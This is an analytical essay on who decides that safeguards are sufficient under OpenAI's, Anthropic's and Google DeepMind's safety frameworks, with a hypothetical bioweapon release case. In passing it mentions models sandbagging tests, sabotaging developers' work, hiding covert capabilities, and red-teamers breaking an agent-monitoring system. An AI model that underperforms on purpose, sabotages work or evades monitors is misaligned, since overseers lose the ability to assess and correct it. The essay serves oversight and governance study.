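# Who judges safeguards sufficient at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and whether any developer's check is stronger than Anthropic's

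## Why it matters who decides that safeguards are good enough

A safety framework is a public policy in which a developer of advanced AI states which dangerous abilities it looks for in its models, which safeguards those abilities require, and who decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Frameworks cover only the worst outcomes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

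METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of safety frameworks for AI developers in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one that September. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write their own, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published one. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but legislators have since built on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, names California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act as laws that do so. The California law requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe in it how they review whether their safeguards are adequate when deciding on a release, but it leaves that review to the developers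 themselves.

### From a threshold to a release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory, which makes the Gemini models) word their frameworks differently, but all three follow roughly the same sequence. Biological weapons are the clearest example.

A company first sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs additional safeguards. OpenAI sets its threshold at a model that gives someone with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 did. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contain similar thresholds.

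The company then tests the model. Refusals would obscure what the model knows, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best supporting software available. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what users might later extract. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the real ones, so that its staff have some warning before a model reaches them.

If the model has crossed the threshold, engineers add safeguards. They train it to refuse, monitor how people use it, close abusers' accounts, restrict the riskiest functions to vetted customers, and guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. Staff and sometimes outsiders test the safeguards by attacking them, and the company estimates the residual risk, which is the danger that remains with the safeguards in place. At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches one of the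 company's main thresholds also needs a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic collects its estimates in a Risk Report every three to six months, so its steps are less closely tied to individual launches.

The last step is the sufficiency decision, in which somebody concludes that the residual risk is low enough. OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google DeepMind asks whether they have brought it to an "acceptable level". Anthropic's executives judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide on the release plans that follow from it.

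The steps before that decision produce evidence, which cannot stop a release by itself. A company could set a sensible threshold, test honestly, find that its safeguards sometimes fail, and release the model anyway because it judges the failures tolerable. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, and these conditions make a framework look binding. But Microsoft, for example, promises to pause if "we identify a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate", and its own executive officers, or their delegates, make the final decision on release. A promise to wait until safeguards suffice does not commit a company to any delay if the people who want the release can declare the safeguards sufficient.

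Companies also rely on judgement earlier, when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI bases this decision partly on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February, when it released Claude Opus 4.6, that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". A company that concludes its model is below the threshold never has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

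A self-judged promise still has some value, because it obliges the company to run the tests and write down its reasons. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the results, and Anthropic shows its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 of its staff. An executive who overrides bad findings therefore leaves a record, and some executives will hesitate for that reason. But the deterrent is embarrassment, which mostly comes after the release.

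### Five questions

The same five questions serve for every company:

1. Who makes the decision?
2. How definite is the standard?
3. Who can overrule it?
4. Which outsiders see the evidence, and do they test, review or decide?
5. Can the company change the rule itself?

The decision-maker's responsibilities matter more than their job title. A chief executive is responsible for both revenue and safety, while a safety committee may be responsible for safety alone. That helps, unless the chief executive picks the committee's members and may ignore them.

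If a rule barred a company from releasing a model while ten testers could get a working weapons protocol out of it within a week, anyone with the test results could tell whether the company had broken the rule. It is much harder to show that a company has breached a standard such as "acceptable". But a company that sets a precise standard can commit itself to a number that it later cannot measure. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a safety margin wide enough to cover a sixfold scale-up of its models, and a year later the company reported that its techniques could not support confident predictions of that sort.

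Overruling a release decision requires a check, which is a person or body, other than those who want the release, that can question, delay, stop or reverse the decision. These powers differ greatly. A board that can only reverse a decision afterwards may still do some good while the model runs on the company's own servers, but once the company has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies. A check that never hears about the disagreement won't know to use any of these powers.

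The question about outsiders needs the most care, because companies describe very different arrangements in similar language.

Outside testers can find problems that a company missed, but the company still decides what those findings mean for a release. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers fixed safety problems the two bodies had found. In the spring of 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

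External review goes further, because an outsider reads the company's argument about risk and judges whether the conclusion is sound. METR did this in March 2026 for Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, and it also reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The practice is still new. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and they could cite only a few early examples of even the lowest level. They also found that most outside evaluators get the same access as any paying user and work under confidential contracts or with no contract, and that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of work that uses inside information.

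Outside reviewers have authority only if they can refuse approval, as an aviation regulator can for a new aircraft design. A reviewer who thinks an AI company has misjudged the risk can publish a damning report, but the company can still release the model. Anthropic recommends stronger oversight for the industry. It says in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and determine which safety arguments "are adequate", though for now its own executives decide this for Anthropic.

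Developers can also rewrite the rules that their safeguards must meet. Anthropic's original policy, according to GovAI, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and stopped promising to meet its full recommendations regardless of what competitors do. The company has issued nine versions since 2023. Google DeepMind published four versions of its own policy between May 2024 and April 2026. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a new version of its policy while it paused its largest planned training run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Revisions can also tighten a rule. An April 2026 amendment gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the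 company's management, the power to request external reviews and to approve the reviewers. Revision is worrying when a company's rule forbids a release and the people who want the release can rewrite the rule.

### A test case

Suppose a company tests a new, finished model and finds that it can guide someone with an ordinary science degree through making a known biological weapon, so the model has crossed the threshold. Engineers add refusals and monitoring. The internal safety staff repeatedly get past these safeguards and report that they are insufficient. Two more months of work might fix them. The chief executive reads the report, thinks the staff are overcautious, notes that a competitor already sells a comparable model, and wants to release on Monday.

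What happens next under each company's rules? The story is invented, but Brundage and colleagues describe safety teams facing similar internal pressure to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time. The story includes a competitor because all three companies leave themselves some room to consider what other developers have already released.

The case shows whether anyone without a stake in Monday's launch gets to examine the disagreement before Monday, and what that person can do about it. Agreement between the staff and the chief executive wouldn't show this, because even a very weak check looks fine then. The staff may still be wrong, since safety staff can be too cautious and the chief executive may understand the evidence perfectly well.

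### For and against letting a company judge itself

The companies have sound reasons for keeping the decision. They trained the models and know them best, and outsiders often lack the access they would need to assess the risk properly. Governments could demand that access, but Brundage and colleagues, who favour much more outside scrutiny, concede that most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough people with the skills to use it. Some of the evidence is also dangerous to share, because a detailed account of how a model might help with a pathogen, or of where its safeguards are weak, would help someone who wanted to cause harm.

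Speed is another reason, because developers change their models constantly and an auditor's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The science is also immature, so an outside judge would have no settled standard to apply. Google DeepMind writes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests or safeguards future models will need. Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

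But the company that decides whether a model is too risky to release is also racing to release it. Brundage and colleagues call this conflict of interest structural, meaning that it exists even where everyone involved is honest. They add that close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. They draw a comparison with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes they attribute partly to excessive self-certification, with commercial pressure overriding safety concerns. The analogy is imperfect, since aviation had mature engineering standards and AI does not. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI models and could expect more work if companies took up the proposal, but the incentive they describe is hard to deny.

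Of the companies' reasons for judging their own safeguards, expertise and secrecy look weakest. Companies already show confidential accounts to financial auditors and let hired hackers into confidential systems, under strict terms, so secrecy is mainly a reason to choose outsiders carefully and require them to keep what they learn confidential. Competition is a reason about how strict the standard should be, and an outside judge could take competitors into account just as an executive does.

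Speed is a better argument, at least against an outside veto on every minor update. It is less persuasive for the rare model that crosses a new threshold. OpenAI expects that most of its releases may be able to reuse safeguards it has already tested. That would leave few decisions like the one in the test case, so delaying those by a few weeks would do little harm.

The science is immature, which is a good reason to keep the standard flexible. But the more flexible the standard is, the more the outcome depends on who applies it and what they stand to gain.

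Outside reviewers have interests too. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Today's AI evaluators rely on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, so a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to find the safeguards sufficient.

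## Anthropic's written rule, the yardstick

The yardstick is a 21-page document, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

### Two signatures

Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft each Risk Report. Colleagues look for gaps in the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. Everything then goes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Under Anthropic's rules, these two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any release or development plans that follow from it. Afterwards, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report, the decision and the internal criticism.

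The officer's job has existed since the first version of the policy, according to GovAI. The officer approves development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, sees that the work has enough resources, proposes amendments, and decides what the policy means where its wording is unclear. On a plain reading, the chief executive cannot make the sufficiency decision alone, so the officer is the closest thing Anthropic has to an everyday check. But the company does not state what happens if the two disagree, who appoints the officer, or whether the chief executive can dismiss an officer who refuses to sign. If the chief executive can find a more agreeable officer, the second signature is a much weaker check.

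The board and the Trust have a veto only when a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead with a release. Executives sometimes use this argument to claim that their model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same threat. When a decision relies on it this heavily, Anthropic requires both bodies to approve the Risk Report. The report must then compare the company's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

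This is the firmest check in the policy, and it covers the excuse that developers in a race are most tempted to use. An executive can avoid it fairly easily, though, by maintaining that the safeguards work, which requires no approval from either body. Anthropic also doesn't name anyone to judge whether a marginal-risk argument played a "major" role. The Trust's strength depends on corporate documents outside the policy, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

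### What the safeguards must achieve

For each capability threshold, Anthropic gives its own plan and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry. For known biological and chemical weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee that it will.

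Anthropic's firmer promise is to keep its protections at least as strong as its existing ones, called ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"). These include classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous material. The classifiers must be at least as robust as the first set Anthropic built for the purpose, which engineers can test by running the same attacks against the old and new ones. But this minimum stays fixed while the models improve. For new kinds of weapon, where a model could replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, Anthropic promises protections of the same strength over a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry go further, with safeguards that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to beat reliably.

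Above the floor, the decision depends on whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. Each Risk Report must explain whether Anthropic believes they do, and the policy sets no maximum level of risk. The company promises to admit when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, but it could still release that model.

### The Risk Reports

A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. It describes the test results, the safeguards, and the remaining risk from each threat. It should also list any safeguards described in the previous report that the company has since weakened.

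Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) on eight numbered claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A critic can challenge a single claim, which is much harder to do with a general assurance that a model is safe. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

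Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, though. When it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks, and the officer must approve the deployment. But the steps for collecting internal criticism and informing the board and the Trust are part of the Risk Report procedure, and Anthropic does not repeat them for these single-model analyses. Anthropic could therefore launch a model between two reports before either body has seen the staff's objections, unless somebody raises them at one of the Trust's regular briefings.

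### When an outsider must review the evidence

Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess the company's conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide whether the redactions are that extensive. Since April the Trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, or part of one, whether or not it meets these conditions.

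Anthropic chooses the reviewer after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve the choice. The reviewer must understand how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, and its income and reputation must not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire it. It cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic, and the people who do the work and their superiors cannot have relatives, partners or housemates there. These are sensible precautions against a reviewer beholden to the company it reviews, and the Trust's approval means they don't depend only on Anthropic choosing well.

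Anthropic may withhold parts of the report from the reviewers only when the law or the protection of its legal rights requires it. It may divide the sections among several reviewers. They assess the reasoning, record disagreements, recommend ways to reduce the risk, and judge whether the public redactions were reasonable. They must keep confidential information private but may publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. The terms of a particular review can be stricter. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

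Under the policy, an adverse review does not oblige Anthropic to delay a release, withdraw a model or even reply. The timing weakens the review further. The reviewer receives the report after the executives have approved it, within a week of the board and the Trust, and then has 30 days to comment. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment and hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report. It also wants reviewers' judgements to carry weight with the public and its employees, which would put real pressure on the company, but the same pressure that a newspaper can apply.

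A company can meet the policy's threshold for automated research in two ways. It can have models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or it can observe or expect AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. Doubling the rate means fitting two ordinary years of progress into one. If a model's effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold, because the growth compounds.

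On November 9, 2026, Anthropic published an assessment that found Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. The next day it told prospective investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true. But the duty to obtain a review depends on a Risk Report covering a model that has crossed the threshold, so it is unclear whether a forecast about the company's progress triggers that duty. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes external review of its safeguards, so refusing one would be awkward.

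### What the 2026 rewrite changed

The May 2025 version, the last before the rewrite, set a condition on deployment that the current one lacks. Anthropic could deploy a model whose abilities were far enough below the thresholds. If a model had crossed one, the company first had to put the required safeguards in place and confirm that the model did not need stronger ones. In its change log, Anthropic describes the version 2 rule as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

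Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, makes the promise to wait depend on competitors. It now applies in two situations, both involving highly capable models:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
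- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match an individual safeguard adopted by a competitor if it is much better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could match it at similar cost. Anthropic would not necessarily delay anything to do so.

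Neither promise to delay applies in the case that most people worry about, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no lead, and its competitors are not all careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

The omission is deliberate, because Anthropic worries about careful companies stopping alone. It says they would also lose their ability to do safety research, and that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic also dropped its lists of required safeguards for future models because it had found them too rigid, and it now asks what a convincing argument for safety would look like. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic said the new measures would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

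Critics object first that Anthropic broke its promise. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. He also identifies flexibility as the new version's fundamental design principle, which makes its commitments hard to break.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but it supports an exception for when someone independent has confirmed that a real race exists. Under the policy, Anthropic decides that itself.

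Anthropic can still pause development whenever it sees fit, which it says an amendment in April made explicit. It used that freedom in November, when it put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls such steps voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. Six weeks is a significant delay in a close race, and it is evidence that the executives mean what they say. But the people who began the pause can also end it until Anthropic writes such steps into its rules.

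### Who can change the rule

The chief executive and the officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust is only consulted, so it cannot block an amendment, even one that removes its power to refuse reviewers. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the changes. None of the four amendments since February changed this procedure.

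The change log shows that Anthropic has rewritten requirements it had to meet itself. In 2024 it found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. In July 2026 it specified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the automated-research threshold, even if that progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good.

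### The test case under Anthropic's rules

Suppose Anthropic built the model that can guide a science graduate through making a known biological weapon. The model has crossed a threshold, so the company must have protections at least as strong as ASL-3. If the staff can show that the new classifiers are weaker than the original ones, a release on Monday would depart from the company's plan. Any employee could then report a breach, anonymously if they wished, and Anthropic would have to investigate promptly and tell the board if it confirmed a material safety risk. If the new classifiers are as strong as the original ones and the staff can get past both, the dispute is a matter of judgement and goes to the chief executive and the officer.

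An officer's refusal to sign should stop the launch, but if the officer signs, little else would prevent it. The chief executive's reasons for going ahead are that the staff are too cautious and that the competitor has a comparable model. Only the second reason could bring in the board and the Trust, and he can leave it out of the written case. The model's skill with weapons does not make it "highly capable" in the policy's sense, so Anthropic need not seek an external review or apply its promises to delay. The Trust could request a review if it heard about the dispute, but the reviewer's 30 days would end well after Monday.

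Version 2, the 2024 rules, would have constrained the chief executive more, because it required any system on general release to withstand intensive attacks by testers. Anthropic would still have judged its own safeguards, but its executives would have had to declare that the safeguards had passed after their own staff had repeatedly broken them.

### What a stronger check would require

Another developer's check would be stronger than Anthropic's if its rules required someone who does not answer to the chief executive to approve the safeguards before release. That requirement would have to cover every model that crosses a threshold, whatever reason the executives give for going ahead. A power to stop the release would be nearly as strong, provided that whoever held it heard the staff's objections before the launch. In either case, the executives must not be able to avoid the check by replacing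 that person or rewriting the rule.

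## OpenAI's written rule: an advisory group, a final executive decision and "sufficiently minimize"

Before OpenAI releases a model that has crossed one of its thresholds, a standing group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), assesses the safeguards and gives advice. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates makes the decision, and may reject the advice or decide without it. Anthropic has no such group, and its chief executive shares the decision with one other officer.

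### Which rules apply now

The rules are in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, on August 18, 2026, that it would revise the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. AI agents in an OpenAI test had broken into another company's systems, and an upcoming model, Astra, showed signs of reaching the framework's higher threshold.

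OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version yet. It is not among the posts from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with a new model on November 17, still used version 2's categories and thresholds.

OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and to write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. The document gives no figure for an acceptable level. It refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a deployment.

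### From test results to a recommendation

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a model at Critical could open an unprecedented route.

The process covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, major new agents that only its staff will use, and changes such as publishing a model's weights. SAG settles unclear cases. OpenAI can skip the process for a new model if an existing report covers the risks that model might pose.

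Staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The biological tests cover five stages of creating a weapon, from idea to release, and include questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI plans either to find a method that overcomes this or to assume the model's ability is at the upper end of the likely range.

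The results go to SAG in a Capabilities Report. SAG can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts. OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule this out. That is reassuring, because a model judged to be below the threshold does not go through the rest of the process.

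Once a model has crossed a threshold, staff compile a Safeguards Report. They list the ways in which the harm could come about, match safeguards to each, and describe how well those safeguards work, how much risk remains and where the evidence is weak. OpenAI then requires SAG to weigh four things:

- how capable the model is, according to the Capabilities Report;
- what severe harm that ability could lead to, with advice from experts where SAG needs it;
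- which safeguards are in place and how well they work;
- how much risk already exists because other developers have released models with similar abilities, given any public evidence of their safeguards.

If SAG is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, it can recommend deployment. It can also ask for more tests of the safeguards. If it finds them insufficient, it can recommend stronger safeguards or a different kind of deployment, such as a release to fewer people.

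The list does not include a flat recommendation against release. When SAG finds the safeguards insufficient, it is supposed to suggest how the release could become acceptable, and OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A sensible safety engineer would do much of this anyway, but it is odd to ask the people who judge a risk to consider how much their judgement disrupts the launch.

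The process also depends on the staff who write the two reports, but OpenAI does not specify in the framework who they are or whom they answer to. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Whether or not it did, OpenAI could disband or reorganise the team without breaking any rule in the framework about who prepares SAG's evidence.

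### Who advises and who decides

Appendix B, a single page, contains most of what OpenAI has written about power over releases. OpenAI Leadership, which the company defines as the chief executive or a person he designates, appoints SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which Leadership may renew. The chair makes any final decision SAG needs to make, and OpenAI expects the position of chair to rotate.

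A group should be harder to pressure than one officer, and it brings more kinds of expertise. But because the chair has the last word within SAG, an executive who wants a favourable recommendation needs to persuade only one person, whom he or his predecessor chose. OpenAI says the members' short terms combine fresh perspectives with continuity, which is a fair reason for them. But short terms also weaken the members further, because a chief executive can wait a few months and not reappoint a difficult one.

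OpenAI sets no rules about who may serve on the advisory group. The framework describes the members as a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders, which could include a head of product. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, describes them as "internal safety leaders". Neither description excludes someone whose bonus or reputation depends on the launch.

Leadership has much broader powers. The chief executive or his delegate is responsible for "making all final decisions", including whether to deploy a model and whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without SAG's participation, so that SAG cannot "filibuster".

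OpenAI allows Leadership to go ahead without SAG at any time and for any reason. There are two reasonable arguments for this. One person is clearly accountable for the outcome, whereas committee members can blame each other, and a committee with a veto could block a release by never finishing its work. But a deadline would solve the second problem. OpenAI could have allowed Leadership to proceed if SAG had not answered within, say, 30 days, and it already has a fast-track procedure for urgent cases.

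Appendix B is also in tension with the rest of the framework. In the main text, OpenAI writes that a model at High "must have" safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before deployment, but in Appendix B, Leadership can accept "any residual risks". Suppose SAG finds the safeguards insufficient, and the chief executive agrees but wants to accept the risk. On a strict reading, the main text forbids deployment, though on a looser one Appendix B allows him to accept the risk. OpenAI doesn't say which passage prevails. In practice it may hardly matter, because a chief executive who wants to release the model can reject SAG's finding and conclude that the safeguards are sufficient.

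OpenAI promises to document the reports SAG receives, along with SAG's decision and reasoning. For major deployments, it also promises to publish its own reasons for going ahead, which it may summarise or redact, but it does not promise to publish SAG's recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decisions, but the framework does not expressly require anyone to tell the committee when Leadership has rejected SAG's advice.

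OpenAI's chief executive can decide that safeguards are sufficient without anyone else's approval. He must receive advice first, unless he chooses to waive that step. Anthropic's rules require a second person to approve the decision along with the chief executive.

### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

Minimizing a risk normally means making it as small as possible. "Sufficiently minimize" means making it small enough, and OpenAI has to decide how small that is.

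It supplies part of this through a method. For each plausible way a model could cause severe harm, OpenAI's staff choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each one works, and an "efficacy threshold" that it has to meet. They then argue for one or more of the claims below. The first three concern people who misuse the model, and the others concern a misaligned model that might cause the harm on its own.

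| Claim | What OpenAI would argue | How it might test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Users cannot get the dangerous help, even with tricks that defeat refusals | Experts and software attack the model, and staff compare their successes with the resources they used |
| Usage monitoring | Monitors stop or catch abusers before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | Testers try to slip past the monitors, and staff time how quickly they fix a known trick |
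| Trust-based access | The people with access will not use the model to cause severe harm | Staff widen access in steps and watch for abuse |
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out the harm by itself | Staff test it on long tasks without human direction |
| Value alignment | The model avoids harmful actions even in unfamiliar situations | Testers build situations that might bring out deception or harmful behaviour |
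| Instruction alignment | The model reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm | Staff observe it at large scale in realistic settings |
| System oversight | People and monitoring software detect and stop harmful actions | Testers act as a hostile AI agent, or train one |
| System architecture | The model lacks the access it would need | Testers attack the restrictions |

This rule has some substance because OpenAI's staff must identify the ways a model could lead to disaster and give a reason why each is blocked, rather than just assert that the model is safe. A critic can then point out a danger they missed or a test that proves less than they think. For example, the staff might argue that the model's refusals would hold against most people seeking a biological weapon, and that monitors would catch the few who got past them. If testers get past the refusals within an afternoon,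 the argument depends entirely on the monitors.

The rule is firmest on security, where OpenAI lists practices it will require for any model at High, including strong authentication, separation of duties, continuous monitoring by on-call staff, and regular validation by outside auditors. These practices protect the company's systems and the model's weights, but they do little about a paying customer who asks for help with a pathogen.

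For everything else, OpenAI offers only examples. It warns that its lists are not a "definitive checklist" and that many of the techniques need more research. Its general test for misuse is circular, because it defines sufficient safeguards as those where one or more of the claims "sufficiently" address every plausible known route to severe harm.

Numerical efficacy thresholds could fill the gap, but OpenAI chooses them case by case and does not name who must approve them. The company promises to decide before testing which scores would indicate a dangerous ability, but it makes no such promise for safeguard tests. Staff could therefore learn that testers need twenty hours to break a safeguard and only then decide that twenty hours is enough. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on one set of cyberattack tests and that OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards as a whole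 sufficient. The framework contains no threshold that a score of 85% would have failed.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that the framework's passages on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The post credits version 2 with a more sensible structure and with taking seriously the danger from misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally, but it finds OpenAI's ideas for protecting against misaligned models inadequate.

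OpenAI described the same revision as bringing "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimize a risk. Both descriptions are partly right. Version 2 demands a fuller argument than its predecessor, which gives someone inside the company more material for challenging a bad decision. But requiring a fuller argument doesn't make the standard stricter, because OpenAI could write an excellent Safeguards Report, find that a serious risk remains, and call the result sufficient without contradicting the framework.

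OpenAI could set a precise level of assurance without claiming to know the exact probability of a catastrophe. For example, it could require that a team of skilled attackers, given a fixed budget and number of weeks, fail to obtain a complete weapons protocol. This test would be crude, and attackers would eventually find methods it missed. But it would let SAG's members report to an executive that the model had failed a test, instead of reporting only their discomfort.

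Anthropic's standard is firmer in one respect, because its protections must be at least as strong as the ones it already has, and engineers can compare the two. But OpenAI still promises to hold back any model at High until the safeguards are sufficient, which is firmer than Anthropic's approach of weighing risks against benefits, adopted when it dropped a comparable promise in February 2026. An OpenAI executive must at least be willing to endorse the conclusion that the safeguards are good enough.

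### The rule OpenAI replaced

The first version of the framework, a December 2023 beta, had a simpler test. OpenAI (2023) scored each model as low, medium, high or critical for each kind of risk, both before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below.

An outsider with the scorecard could check a release against this rule. OpenAI would plainly have broken its commitment if it had released a model that still scored high after safeguards. The scores still involved judgement, and OpenAI's leaders still made the decisions, but the company had written down which scores ruled out a release.

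OpenAI now calls the method behind those scores flawed. Staff got the score after safeguards by rerunning the tests of dangerous abilities on the protected model. A model that refuses every question about pathogens would do very badly on a biology test and so appear harmless, even if a simple trick could switch off the refusals. The test would also miss the benefit of closing abusers' accounts, because that doesn't change the model's answers. Under Version 2, OpenAI instead assesses how well each safeguard withstands people trying to get past it, which is a much better test.

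But OpenAI could have improved the old rule's bad measure and kept its definite limit, instead of replacing both. It gave a convincing reason for replacing the measure, but its explanation does not justify removing the limit unless one accepts that the science was too young for any limit at all.

### When a competitor is less careful

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's reasoning is that such a release raises the danger in the world whatever OpenAI does, so its own safeguards then prevent less harm. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

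- it judges that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

These terms are better than a simple right to match the competition. Having to acknowledge publicly that it is weakening its safeguards discourages a company from doing so, because it will expect angry questions from customers and legislators. The requirement to stay ahead of the competitor also rules out copying the worst practice in the industry.

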